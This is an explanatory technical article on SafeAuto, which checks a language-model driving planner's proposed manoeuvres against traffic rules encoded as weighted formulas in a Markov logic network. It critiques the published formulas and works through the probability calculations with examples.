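# Checking a learned driving planner's decisions against traffic rules with Markov logic networks

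## What a learned planner decides and why its decisions are checked

The planner in an automated car makes driving decisions at two levels. A high-level action is a named manoeuvre, such as stop, keep going or turn left. A low-level action is a number or a short series of numbers, such as a speed, a steering value or a path for the next three seconds. A learned planner is a model trained on recorded drives. In recent years, several research groups have used multimodal large language models, which take in images or video as well as text, as planners.

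A learned planner can describe a scene correctly and still propose an illegal action. One remedy is a post-hoc check, a separate program that tests the planner's proposal and leaves the planner itself unchanged. The check described here uses a Markov logic network, a set of weighted logical formulas that together define probabilities. The formulas express traffic rules, and the check calculates which action is most probable given those rules and what the cameras have detected. If that action contradicts the planner's, the planner has to produce another proposal. *SafeAuto*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues at the University of Chicago, the self-driving company Nuro and three other institutions, added this check to a language-model planner. It was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. A successor, GuardAD (May 2026), extends the check to moving road users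 and to changes over time.

### From video to a driving decision

SafeAuto's planner is Video-LLaVA, a fairly small open model that Zhang and colleagues trained further on driving data. Its video version receives a short clip from the car's camera and a text list of the car's recent speed, curvature, acceleration and course. It then answers three questions in order. The first is what the car is doing or should do, and a typical answer is that the car is slowing down to stop. The second is why, and the answer might be the red light at the intersection ahead. The third is a request for control values, and the model writes something like a speed of 2.69 and a course of 0.00, which other software can translate into commands.

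Each answer a language model writes depends in part on its earlier answers, so a wrong manoeuvre in the first answer can carry over into the speed and steering. This is a good reason to check that first answer. The model also writes its justification after it has chosen an action, so a sensible justification is weak evidence that the model chose the action for that reason.

### Why a planner breaks rules it has seen

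Training scores the planner on how closely it reproduces recorded drives, with no term for legality. If a recorded driver rolled through a stop sign, the planner scores better by doing the same. Rules that seldom apply have little effect on the score, whether or not the planner follows them. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) similarly notes that, for a related class of models, accurately predicting actions does not establish that the actions comply with traffic law.

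Some developers have therefore written the rules into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Zhang and colleagues consider this insufficient because language models hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that their input does not support. A rule in the prompt can make a lawful answer more likely, but it cannot prevent an unlawful one. This argument is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues give no violation rates for a planner with the rules in its prompt.

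Exam questions provide better evidence. *DriveQA* (2025), a driving-knowledge test for language models, described the models' reasoning about rarely needed traffic rules as understudied. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took rules from the official driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries, staged them in a driving simulator, and put four-option multiple-choice questions to 14 multimodal models. On questions about a single rule, the best model, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9% correctly. When one rule required a type of manoeuvre and another forbade it, so that the model had to know which took priority, it answered 44.2% correctly. Guessing would give 25%. Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample of 100 questions from each level of the test.

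Poor vision explains only a little of this. When Ma and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions of the scene, the best score on conflicting rules rose to 47.4%. They also had five weaker open models retrieve outside knowledge, on top of reasoning step by step, which added between 2.6 and 4.6 percentage points on average. Further training on the benchmark's own material helped much more. That material included all of the single rules, yet the best retrained model still missed about one in ten questions on single rules and about four in ten on conflicts.

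Answering a question about a junction is a different task from driving through it, so these figures are limited evidence of how a model would drive. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Still, it seems safe to conclude that training a model on a rule does not guarantee that the model will apply it.

### Violations on public roads

Regulators have documented reports of cars already in use breaking traffic law. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises and remains legally responsible. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, drawn from complaints, crash reports and the press. In six of the crash reports, a Tesla entered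 an intersection against a red light and then collided with other vehicles; four of those crashes caused injuries. Some of the cars appear to have stopped completely, then driven on while the light was still red. NHTSA opened the investigation because of these reports; they are not its findings.

A car that stops at a red light and then sets off while it is still red may have misread the signal, or it may have read the signal correctly and chosen badly. NHTSA's follow-up letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), covers both whether the system detects signals, signs and lane markings accurately and whether it responds to them appropriately. The distinction matters because a rule check can correct only errors in the response.

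A driverless car can make a wrong decision that follows from the facts it has, because those facts are wrong. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, says the car then sent a remote human assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and a planner trained only to imitate ordinary traffic may learn to do the same.

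The Austin case was one of many. Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it did so because its cars would stop for a school bus and then move off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further query into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents took place after Waymo had declared the repair complete, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

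The incidents show that even cars with far more engineering behind them than SafeAuto's planner break rules as basic as stopping for a red light, though they are not direct evidence about the planner itself.

### A traffic rule as a logical formula

To test a proposal against a rule, a program needs the rule in a form that it can evaluate. The smallest unit is the predicate, a statement about the scene that is either true or false. SolidRedLight(x) is true if there is a solid red light in scene x, and Stop(x) is true if the car stops in that scene. A formula joins predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The rule that a red light implies a stop becomes:

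SolidRedLight(x) ⟹ Stop(x)

The arrow stands for implication, which has a narrower meaning in logic than in ordinary speech. An implication is false only when its condition holds and its consequence does not, which here means that the light is red and the car does not stop. The formula is true in every other situation, so when the light is not red, it is true whether or not the car stops.

The formula "if the light is red, the car stops" is true whenever the light is green, whatever the car does, so it favours no action over another. A rule check needs this property because a rule about red lights should make no difference on green. The formula being true on green doesn't mean that the car should go, since a pedestrian may be crossing. It also doesn't imply that the light is red whenever the car stops, because a car may stop for many other reasons.

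Zhang and colleagues introduce their method with the rule "red light implies stop", but the formula they tested on video is weaker. It forbids the car to accelerate, pass on the left or yield at a solid red light, so a car that holds a steady speed through the light satisfies it. The simpler rule is enough for following the steps of the check, but the difference matters when judging what the check can catch.

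### The steps of the check

Before any drive, Zhang and colleagues took traffic rules from the California Driver Handbook, used the language model GPT-4o to turn the text into formulas, and set the formulas' weights through training. The greater a formula's weight, the more it counts against an action that breaks it.

The facts come from the current scene. An object detector finds traffic lights and signs in the camera image, and the car's recent control values show whether it was, say, braking or turning. The planner's proposal is also a fact. If the planner's output is to accelerate, the predicate MLLMAccelerate(x) becomes true (the prefix is short for multimodal large language model). Another formula, MLLMAccelerate(x) ⟹ Accelerate(x), then counts in favour of accelerating. The check therefore treats the proposal as evidence, which strong enough rules can outweigh.

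Suppose the light is red, the planner proposes to accelerate, and the only available actions are accelerating and stopping. Suppose also that the red-light rule has a weight of 3 and the planner's proposal has a weight of 1 (both numbers are invented). Stopping scores 3 because it satisfies the rule, while accelerating scores 1 because it agrees with the planner. A formula converts these scores into probabilities, giving the higher score the higher probability, so the check favours stopping.

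If the light is green, the red-light rule is true under either action and adds 3 to both totals. Accelerating scores 4 and stopping scores 3, so the check approves the planner's proposal to accelerate. If the light is red but the detector misses it, the rule's condition counts as false. The scores are then the same as on green, and the check again approves accelerating.

Finally, the software compares the most probable action with the planner's proposal. If they agree, the proposal stands. If they contradict each other, the software changes the question and asks the planner again. For free-text answers, it adds a suggestion, such as that the car should stop. For multiple-choice answers, it removes the options that the check rejected. In both cases, the planner writes the new answer itself before the software asks it about control values.

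### SafeAuto's other parts and its two datasets

SafeAuto's two other parts act on the planner rather than on its output. One is a training loss for numbers that penalises a wrong digit less the closer it is to the right one and weights the leading digits most heavily. The other is a retrieval component that finds the most similar past drives in the training data and gives them to the planner as examples.

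Zhang and colleagues tested all three parts on recorded drives, so the planner's answers did not control a car. They used two public datasets, each arranged as a series of conversations about driving scenes.

| | BDD-X | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the planner | Video, with control values from the past seven frames | Six camera images of one moment, with the car's positions over the past three seconds |
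| Form of the high-level action | Free text | Multiple choice, for speed and steering |
| Numbers to predict | Speed and course in the next frame | Path over the next three seconds |
| Training conversations | 16,390 | 3,447 |
| Test conversations | 2,123 | 685 |

The planner's answer has to be translated into predicates before the check can use it, and the method of translation depends on the form of the answer. In BDD-X the planner may write that the car is slowing down and then comes to a stop. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o to translate such sentences by choosing from a list of 16 actions. In DriveLM the options have fixed wording, so a lookup table is sufficient, but the translation loses some detail. "Driving fast" and "driving very fast" become the same predicate, and steering slightly to the left counts as going straight.

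Without any of SafeAuto's three parts, the planner broke one of the encoded rules in 11.64% of cases on BDD-X but in only 1.03% on DriveLM, so there was less to correct on DriveLM. DriveLM contains many simple scenes in which the car only drives straight ahead.

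## How traffic rules are written as logical formulas

The meaning of a rule violation rate depends on the rules used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues published all their formulas, 35 for BDD-X and 29 for DriveLM, so readers can compare them with the California handbook. Fewer than half of the formulas state a traffic rule. Several of those are less strict than the handbook, and a few penalize lawful driving.

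### From handbook to formula

GPT-4o translated the handbook in two steps, each with its own prompt. It first rewrote each passage as rules of the form "When [conditions], you should/should not [action] (unless [conditions])." The prompt for this step lists the manoeuvres of interest, such as stopping, merging and turning, and excludes instructions like checking the mirrors. If a passage contained nothing relevant, GPT-4o returned "None".

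In the second step, GPT-4o turned each rule into a formula. It had to choose the action from a list of 15 predicates, but the prompt has no such list for conditions. An obligation becomes a condition that implies an action, and a ban becomes a condition that implies the action's absence. The prompt includes an instruction to skip permissions, which the handbook often marks with the word "may".

Both prompts use the same passage as a worked example. It comes from the page on traffic lanes in California DMV's *California Driver’s Handbook*, the guide that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes for drivers. Drivers must stay to the right of double solid yellow lines, with three exceptions:

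- they are in a carpool lane that has a designated entrance on the left;
- signs direct them to the other side of the road because their own side is closed;
- they are turning left across a single set of the lines to enter or leave a driveway or private road, or making a U-turn.

Two sets of double lines at least two feet apart count as a barrier, which drivers may cross only at designated openings.

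The first step hardly changes this passage. The condition moves to the front, and the exceptions follow the word "unless". The second step splits the rule up, because the exceptions belong to different manoeuvres. Formulas use the symbol ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". With the predicate names from the prompt, and connectives that follow the rule's wording, the part about a single set of lines becomes:

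LeftSingleSetDoubleYellow ∧ ¬InHOVCarpoolWithLeftEntrance ∧ ¬Construction ⟹ ¬ChangeToLeftLane ∧ ¬LeftPass

AdjacentSingleSetDoubleYellow ∧ ¬EnterOrExitDriveway ∧ ¬EnterOrExitPrivateRoad ⟹ ¬MakeLeftTurn

The upper formula forbids the car from changing to the left lane or passing on the left when there is a double yellow line on the left, the car is not in the special carpool lane and there is no construction. The lower formula forbids a left turn across the line unless the car is entering or leaving a driveway or private road. The U-turn exception needs no separate formula because neither formula forbids a U-turn. Two more formulas deal with the barrier and its openings.

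The translation is careful, but Zhang and colleagues wrote it into the prompt as an example for GPT-4o to follow, so it is not evidence of how well GPT-4o translated the rest of the handbook. They do not report how accurate GPT-4o's translations were or describe anyone checking them. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, who formalise German traffic law from legal texts and court decisions, also write each rule in plain language first, so that lawyers can evaluate the wording before it becomes logic. Lawyers could review SafeAuto's "when … unless" sentences in the same way.

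Neither published set includes any of the double-yellow formulas. The BDD-X set has no predicates for lane markings, and the DriveLM set has predicates for five kinds of line, but not for double yellow lines. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the final formulas. Perception was probably the main constraint, since a formula is useful only if the system can tell whether its condition holds. The lane lines in DriveLM, for example, come from a map supplied with the recordings rather than from the object detector.

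### What the formulas do

Zhang and colleagues describe all 35 BDD-X formulas as based on traffic rules, but only 10 mention a traffic light or sign. The examples in this table are from BDD-X.

| What the formula does | BDD-X | DriveLM | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a traffic rule | 10 | 15 | NoLeftTurnSign(x) ⟹ ¬TurnLeft(x) |
| Carries on the car's recent motion | 7 | 7 | HCSDecelerate(x) ⟹ Decelerate(x) ∨ Stop(x) |
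| Resolves a conflict over a lane change | 2 | 0 | HCSLeft(x) ∧ MLLMChangeToRightLane(x) ⟹ ChangeToLeftLane(x) |
| Favours the planner's proposal | 16 | 7 | MLLMKeep(x) ⟹ Keep(x) |
| Total | 35 | 29 | |

Each action has one planner formula. On an open road with no lights or signs, none of the BDD-X traffic rules applies, so the result depends on the planner's proposal and on what the car was doing a moment ago.

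The prefix HCS marks a predicate that comes from the car's recent control values. Formulas that use these predicates predict how driving usually continues. For example, a car that has been braking will probably brake further or stop. These formulas don't express traffic law and can conflict with the formulas that do, in which case the weights determine the outcome. If a car has been holding a steady speed and a stop sign comes into view, one formula favours keeping or raising the speed while another favours slowing or stopping.

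A similar problem arises when a car is waiting at a red light and the light turns green. The formula for a car that has recently stopped favours staying put or slowing down. Both sets include a predicate for a green light, but no formula uses it, so support for moving off has to come from the planner's proposal.

The formulas about recent motion make more sense given the BDD-X task, in which the planner describes what a human driver did in a recorded clip. Knowing that the car was already braking helps the planner describe the clip, but it is much less useful for judging whether the next action is legal.

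When the car has been steering one way and the planner selects the lane on the other side, the two lane-change formulas favour the side the car was steering towards. They seem meant to correct a planner that confuses left and right, and they too are unrelated to traffic law.

### How the traffic rules compare with the handbook

Like the BDD-X set, the DriveLM set lacks the simple rule "red light implies stop". The table below compares the formulas for lights and signs with the handbook. The California DMV may have revised the handbook's wording since GPT-4o translated it, which could explain small differences.

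| Light or sign | Handbook | BDD-X formula | DriveLM formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid red light | Stop; a right turn is allowed after a full stop, unless a sign forbids it | Do not accelerate, pass on the left or yield | Do not drive fast |
| Solid yellow light | Stop if it is safe, otherwise cross with caution | Turn, keep going, stop or decelerate; do not accelerate (ambiguous) | Do not drive fast |
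| Red left arrow | Stop and do not turn | Do not turn left or make a U-turn | Do not steer left |
| Yellow left arrow | Complete the turn with caution if stopping is unsafe or the car is already in the intersection | Stop or decelerate | Stop or drive slowly |
| Stop sign | Make a full stop | Stop or decelerate; do not pull over (ambiguous) | None |
| Yield sign | Slow down and be ready to stop | Decelerate | Do not drive fast |

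The BDD-X formula for red lights rules out only three of the 16 actions, so it allows a car to hold its speed through the light, make a U-turn or pass on the right. One of the three prohibited actions is yielding, so the formula counts against a planner that proposes it. This contradicts the California DMV handbook, which tells drivers to yield to anyone with the right of way at a traffic signal, and specifically to pedestrians before turning right on red.

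The DriveLM version is even weaker. The planner chooses among four speeds (stopped, slow, normal and fast), and a red light rules out only fast, so driving through the light at normal speed satisfies the formula. The rule for a yellow left arrow is stricter than the rule for a solid red light.

The formula may be this lenient because the predicates contain no distances, so SolidRedLight(x) is true whether the light is ten metres ahead or a hundred. A car that is still far from the light can lawfully hold its speed for the moment, but "red light implies stop" would treat this as a violation, and would do the same for a car braking on its way to the line. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the choice. They could have required the car to stop or decelerate, as they did for the yellow left arrow in BDD-X. That formula would have flagged a car driving through a red light at a steady speed, but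 it would also have raised some false alarms about cars further away.

The stop-sign formula in BDD-X has a similar gap, because a car that slows down and rolls through the junction satisfies it. In DriveLM, StopSign is on the list of predicates but appears in no formula, so detecting a stop sign does not affect the check. PedCrossingSign, for pedestrian crossings, appears in no formula in either set. In all, the formulas leave 3 of the 20 environmental predicates in BDD-X unused, and 7 of the 29 in DriveLM. The unused ones may be listed because SafeAuto's retrieval component also takes the environmental predicates as input.

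Other formulas are too strict, and they push the planner away from lawful proposals rather than letting unlawful ones pass as lenient formulas do. At a yield sign, the BDD-X formula requires Decelerate, so a planner that proposes to stop for a crossing cyclist violates it unless its description also mentions slowing down. The formula for a yellow left arrow counts against a car that completes its turn when it is already in the intersection, although the handbook recommends completing the turn. For a merging-traffic sign, the BDD-X formula requires Decelerate, but the California DMV tells drivers entering a highway to be at or near the speed of traffic, which often requires accelerating.

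### Missing brackets

Two of the BDD-X formulas mix "and" with "or" and have no brackets to show which part to evaluate first. The usual convention in logic is that ∧ comes before ∨, just as multiplication comes before addition in arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they follow it. Their formula for a yellow light is:

SolidYellowLight(x) ⟹ TurnLeft(x) ∨ TurnRight(x) ∨ Keep(x) ∨ Stop(x) ∨ Decelerate(x) ∧ ¬Accelerate(x)

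Under the usual convention, "do not accelerate" applies only to Decelerate, the last item in the list, so a car that turns left satisfies the formula even if it accelerates as it turns. If brackets enclose the whole list from TurnLeft to Decelerate, "do not accelerate" applies to every item.

The difference matters because the check also considers combinations of actions. A planner may write that the car is accelerating and then turning, which covers two predicates at once. These are the results for some of the actions and combinations that the check allows:

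| Proposed action at a yellow light | Usual convention | Brackets around the list |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Accelerate and turn left | Satisfies the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Accelerate and turn right | Satisfies the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Accelerate and keep going | Satisfies the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Decelerate | Satisfies the rule | Satisfies the rule |

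The version with brackets is closer to the handbook, which tells drivers who cannot stop safely to cross with caution. It is also probably what the formula's author meant, since a ban on accelerating adds little if it applies only to a decelerating car.

The stop-sign formula, StopSign(x) ⟹ Stop(x) ∨ Decelerate(x) ∧ ¬PullOver(x), has the same ambiguity with smaller consequences. Under the usual convention, a car that pulls over and stops satisfies it. If Stop(x) ∨ Decelerate(x) is bracketed, pulling over always breaks the rule. Anyone rebuilding the check from the published formulas would have to guess the grouping of both formulas, and the guess could change the violation rate. The DriveLM formulas avoid the problem because none of them mixes ∧ and ∨.

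### Exceptions, permissions and other road users

None of the 25 final traffic rules has an exception, although the prompts allowed them. Each rule has a single condition (a light, a sign or a line) and applies whenever that condition holds.

Dropping a permission is harmless if no rule forbids the action, but it can cause errors if the permission is an exception to a rule. For example, the handbook permits turning right on red as an exception to the rule that a red light means stop. If a formula required the car to stop at every red light and GPT-4o had skipped this permission, every lawful right turn on red would count as a violation.

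The BDD-X formula avoids this because it does not require the car to stop. It accepts a right turn on red whether or not the car has stopped first. It also accepts left turns on red, which the California DMV allows only from one one-way street onto another. The outcome also depends on how the planner phrases its answer. "Turning right" satisfies the formula, but "accelerating and then turning right" breaks it because of the acceleration, even though a car stopped at the line has to accelerate to turn.

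The existing predicates would have allowed a better formula, such as SolidRedLight(x) ∧ ¬HCSStop(x) ⟹ ¬TurnRight(x), which forbids a right turn on red unless the car has just stopped. This formula would still need an exception for junctions where a sign forbids turning on red, but neither set of predicates includes one for that sign.

In a Markov logic network, other formulas can outweigh a weighted rule but not a hard one. However, the rule's weight is the same in every scene, so the rule is no easier to outweigh when an exception applies than when none does. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that weights help the network handle exceptions.

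A police officer's signal is another exception. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025) reproduces a section of state law that requires people on toll highways and vehicular crossings to obey a highway patrol officer's lawful directions by voice or hand. If an officer waves traffic through a red light, the red-light formula in BDD-X still counts against accelerating, because neither rule set has a predicate for an officer. Adding ¬OfficerDirecting(x) to the rule's condition would be easy, but detecting the officer is harder, and the exception never takes effect if the detector never reports one. The predicates also omit school buses, so the check could not have caught the kind of violation that led to Waymo's recall.

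Right-of-way rules are harder to write as formulas because they involve more than one road user. According to the California DMV, the vehicle that reaches an intersection first goes first, and if two arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. A formula for this rule must refer to at least two vehicles and their order of arrival, which first-order logic can do with a predicate such as ArrivedBefore(a, b). In SafeAuto, however, every predicate takes the whole scene x as its only argument, and none describes another vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. As a result, no traffic rule in either set counts against accelerating when the light is green but someone is still crossing.

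Much of the handbook also relies on the driver's judgement. Drivers may turn, merge or proceed "when it is safe", and the formulas have no equivalent of that phrase. The check can therefore determine only whether a proposal is consistent with a short list of signs and markings, not whether it is lawful.

### California rules in Boston and Singapore

DriveLM's scenes come from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings made in Boston and Singapore, so none of them was filmed in California. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper introducing the collection, explains that the cities were chosen partly to include both right-hand and left-hand traffic. Singapore drives on the left (*NuPlan*, 2021). *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) reports that, among the nuScenes samples for predicting vehicles' paths, Boston accounts for 61%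 of the training set and 57% of the validation set. DriveLM uses its own selection of scenes, so its proportions may differ, but a substantial minority are probably from Singapore.

In Singapore, where people drive on the left, right turns are dangerous because they cross oncoming traffic. The DriveLM set has no predicate for a right arrow, though it has formulas for red and yellow left arrows, which control the equivalent turn in California.

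The lane-line formulas fit poorly for other reasons. One of them forbids steering left when there is a single solid white line on the left. The California DMV describes such a line as marking lanes that go in the same direction, though it also tells drivers not to cross solid lines when merging or leaving a highway. Steering left is also a poor match for changing lanes, because DriveLM counts slight steering as going straight. A gentle lane change across the line may therefore satisfy the formula, while an ordinary left turn at a junction breaks it.

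Two more formulas forbid the car from stopping when a white zigzag line runs beside its lane. The handbook's page on lane markings does not mention zigzag lines, so these formulas seem to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the categories in the nuScenes map. Combined with the red-light formula, they mean that a car that stops at a red light beside a zigzag line breaks one traffic rule, while a car that continues at normal speed breaks none. Other formulas may still shift the result towards stopping, for example if the planner has proposed it.

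For most of the remaining formulas, the difference in jurisdiction probably matters little. Driving fast through a red light or turning left past a no-left-turn sign is illegal in all three places. The formulas apply in each place because they are so general, and a fuller rule set would have to follow local law more closely. *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025), for example, bases its rules on part of the United Kingdom's Highway Code. SafeAuto's formulas are separate from the planner, so a developer could fairly easily translate another country's code and set new weights without retraining the planner.

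## How weighted formulas give each action a probability

Traffic rules, the planner's proposal and the car's recent motion can each favour a different action. SafeAuto settles such conflicts with a Markov logic network, which gives every available action a probability. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) presents the method as a way to combine logic, which can express general rules, with probability, which can handle exceptions and conflicts.

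In ordinary first-order logic, a world that breaks even one formula in a set is impossible. This causes trouble when two formulas conflict, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Rules that people write by hand often conflict. When Richardson and Domingos asked four volunteers to describe their university department in logical formulas, the combined set of 96 was inconsistent. In a Markov logic network, a world that breaks a formula becomes less probable but remains possible.

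### The probability of a world

A formula with a variable stands for many statements, called groundings, one for each object that can replace the variable. One of Richardson and Domingos' examples is Smokes(x) ⟹ Cancer(x), with a weight of 1.5. If the only people are Anna and Bob, this formula has two groundings, Smokes(Anna) ⟹ Cancer(Anna) and Smokes(Bob) ⟹ Cancer(Bob). In a world where both smoke and only Anna has cancer, Anna's grounding is true and Bob's is false.

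The probability of a world depends on how many groundings of each formula are true in it:

P(world) = exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z

Here w₁ is the weight of formula 1, and n₁ is the number of its groundings that are true in that world. The sum in brackets covers all the formulas and is the world's score. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power of the score, so a difference between two scores becomes a ratio between two probabilities. If Bob also had cancer, the score would be 1.5 higher, and the world would be e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable.

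Z is the sum of exp(score) over all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The "Markov" in the name refers to Markov networks, which are probability models drawn as graphs. Here, each ground predicate, such as Smokes(Anna), is a node, and a line joins two nodes if they appear in the same grounding.

A formula's weight is the logarithm of the odds between a world where the formula is true and an otherwise identical world where it is false, but only if the formula can change from true to false while the others stay the same. Richardson and Domingos warn that this is usually impossible when formulas share predicates. For example, switching from accelerating to stopping at a red light satisfies the red-light rule but breaks the formula that supports the planner's proposal.

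### From worlds to actions

By the time the check runs, only the car's action is still open, so the check compares only worlds that agree with the observed facts:

P(action | facts) = exp(score of the action, given the facts) / Z(facts)

The vertical bar means "given", and Z(facts) is the sum of exp(score) over only the available actions, which has far fewer terms than a sum over all possible worlds. SafeAuto's network for BDD-X has 52 predicates, which allow 2^52 worlds, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Fixing the 36 observed predicates leaves 2^16, or 65,536, combinations of the 16 actions, and Zhang and colleagues consider only a short list of these.

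In the introductory example of a red light, stopping scored 3 and accelerating scored 1. Z is then e³ + e¹, or about 22.8, and the probability of stopping is e³ / 22.8, or 0.88. With a green light, accelerating scored 4 and stopping scored 3, so the probability of accelerating is 0.73.

When the light is green, the red-light formula adds 3 points to both scores. This multiplies both values of exp(score), and therefore Z, by e³, so the factor cancels in each action's probability. The same happens with every formula whose condition is false. Richardson and Domingos point out that software can save time by ignoring any grounding that the known facts already make true. A formula that all the available actions break also has no effect on the probabilities, because it adds nothing to any score.

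Z is the same for every action in a given scene, so the action with the highest score also has the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues look for the most probable action, which they could find by comparing scores. The probabilities themselves matter during training, which sets the weights, and on DriveLM, where the software uses them to filter the planner's answer options.

### One scene, one grounding

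Zhang and colleagues' general definition allows predicates to take objects or concepts such as "stop sign" and "red light" as arguments, but their published formulas refer only to the current scene. Each formula therefore has one grounding, so its weight counts either once or not at all.

With this restriction, the network is equivalent to a log-linear classifier, a standard statistical model for sorting cases into categories, which here are the listed actions and combinations of actions. Each formula is a feature with a value of 0 or 1, and the logarithm of a category's probability is the weighted sum of its features minus the logarithm of Z. *Markov Logic* similarly describes the general framework as a log-linear model with one feature for each grounding. Writing the features in logical notation makes them easy to read and edit but doesn't change the probabilities.

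The restriction also makes the calculation simple. Richardson and Domingos tested their method on a database with more than four million possible ground predicates, and they had to estimate probabilities by random sampling. SafeAuto's check can get an exact answer by adding up the weights for each entry in its list and selecting the largest total. For most scenes, a person could do this on paper.

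### What formulas about individual objects would add

At some junctions, one lane has a solid red light while the next lane has a green one. SolidRedLight(x) and SolidGreenLight(x) are then both true of the scene, and the red-light formula counts against accelerating even if the car is in the lane with the green light. A formula with variables for lights and lanes could avoid this mistake (the predicates here are invented):

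RedLight(l) ∧ Controls(l, k) ∧ CarInLane(k) ⟹ ¬Accelerate

The letter l stands for a light and k for a lane, so the condition holds only for a red light that controls the car's own lane.

A formula with a variable also counts once for each object it applies to. Suppose the formula Crossing(p) ⟹ ¬Accelerate has a weight of 3, where p is a pedestrian. Each pedestrian adds a grounding, so accelerating towards three people on a crossing lowers the action's score by 9, compared with 3 for one person. This seems reasonable for people but not for traffic lights. Many junctions have two or three signals that show the same red light, and the driver's duty is the same however many there are. A better condition for lights would be "at least one red light controls this lane", which counts once. SafeAuto's SolidRedLight(x) already works like this, except that it ignores the lane.

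Including individual objects would add little computing time. Facts about other road users would be observed, so they would add groundings to count but no new actions to compare. A formula about pairs of vehicles has at most 900 groundings in a scene with 30 vehicles, and a computer can count those almost instantly. Perception is a more likely reason for leaving individual objects out, because the system would have to identify every object and work out which light belongs to which lane. *GuardAD* (2026) does part of this. Its perception software identifies individual vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and its predicates record facts such as whether there is a vehicle ahead and to the left.

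### A worked example at a red light

Suppose the light is solid red, the car has been holding a steady speed on a straight road, and the planner proposes to accelerate. Only three of the 35 BDD-X formulas have conditions that are true in this scene, so the other 32 cancel. The weights below are invented.

| Formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| SolidRedLight(x) ⟹ ¬Accelerate(x) ∧ ¬LeftPass(x) ∧ ¬Yield(x) | 3 |
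| MLLMAccelerate(x) ⟹ Accelerate(x) | 2 |
| HCSKeep(x) ⟹ Keep(x) ∨ Accelerate(x) | 0.5 |

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the car must choose exactly one of four actions. The action Keep means holding the current speed.

| Action | Red-light rule | Planner's proposal | Recent motion | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.14 |
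| Keep | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.39 |
| Decelerate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.24 |
| Stop | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.24 |

Z is the sum of the exp(score) column, about 85.5. (The probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.)

The check rejects accelerating, but it gives the highest probability to Keep, which means continuing at the same speed through the red light. A larger weight on the red-light formula would not change this, because it would raise the probabilities of Keep, Decelerate and Stop, which all satisfy the formula, by the same factor.

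In this example, the traffic rule removes one option, and the half point for recent motion determines which action replaces it. If the car had been slowing down, the formula HCSDecelerate(x) ⟹ Decelerate(x) ∨ Stop(x) would apply instead. With the same weight of 0.5, it would give Decelerate and Stop 3.5 each and leave Keep at 3.

Only Stop satisfies the simpler rule "red light implies stop", so the other three actions don't receive its weight. The next table compares the two rules and also shows the simpler rule with a weight of 2.

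| Action | Published formula, weight 3 | "Red implies stop", weight 3 | "Red implies stop", weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Keep | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Decelerate | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Stop | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

When "red implies stop" has a weight of 3, the lawful action, stopping, is the most probable. Accelerating is second because it agrees with both the planner and the car's recent motion. If the weight falls to 2, accelerating becomes the most probable action, and the check approves a proposal to speed up at a red light.

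### When the rules outweigh the planner

The weights show in advance when a proposal will fail. Take the planner's proposal and any one alternative. Formulas that both of them satisfy, or that both of them break, add the same amount to each score and make no difference. The alternative therefore has the higher score if:

total weight of the formulas that only the alternative satisfies > total weight of the formulas that only the proposal satisfies

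The check rejects the proposal if at least one alternative on the list passes this test.

With the published red-light formula, the strongest alternative to Accelerate is Keep. Both actions satisfy the formula about recent motion, but only Keep satisfies the red-light formula, and only Accelerate satisfies the planner formula. Keep is more probable because the red-light formula has a weight of 3 and the planner formula has a weight of 2. If the rule is instead "red implies stop", the strongest alternative is Stop, which violates both the planner formula and the formula about recent motion. Stop is still more probable than Accelerate, because those two formulas have a combined weight of 2.5, but the stricter rule needs a weight above 2.5 instead of above 2 to produce this result.

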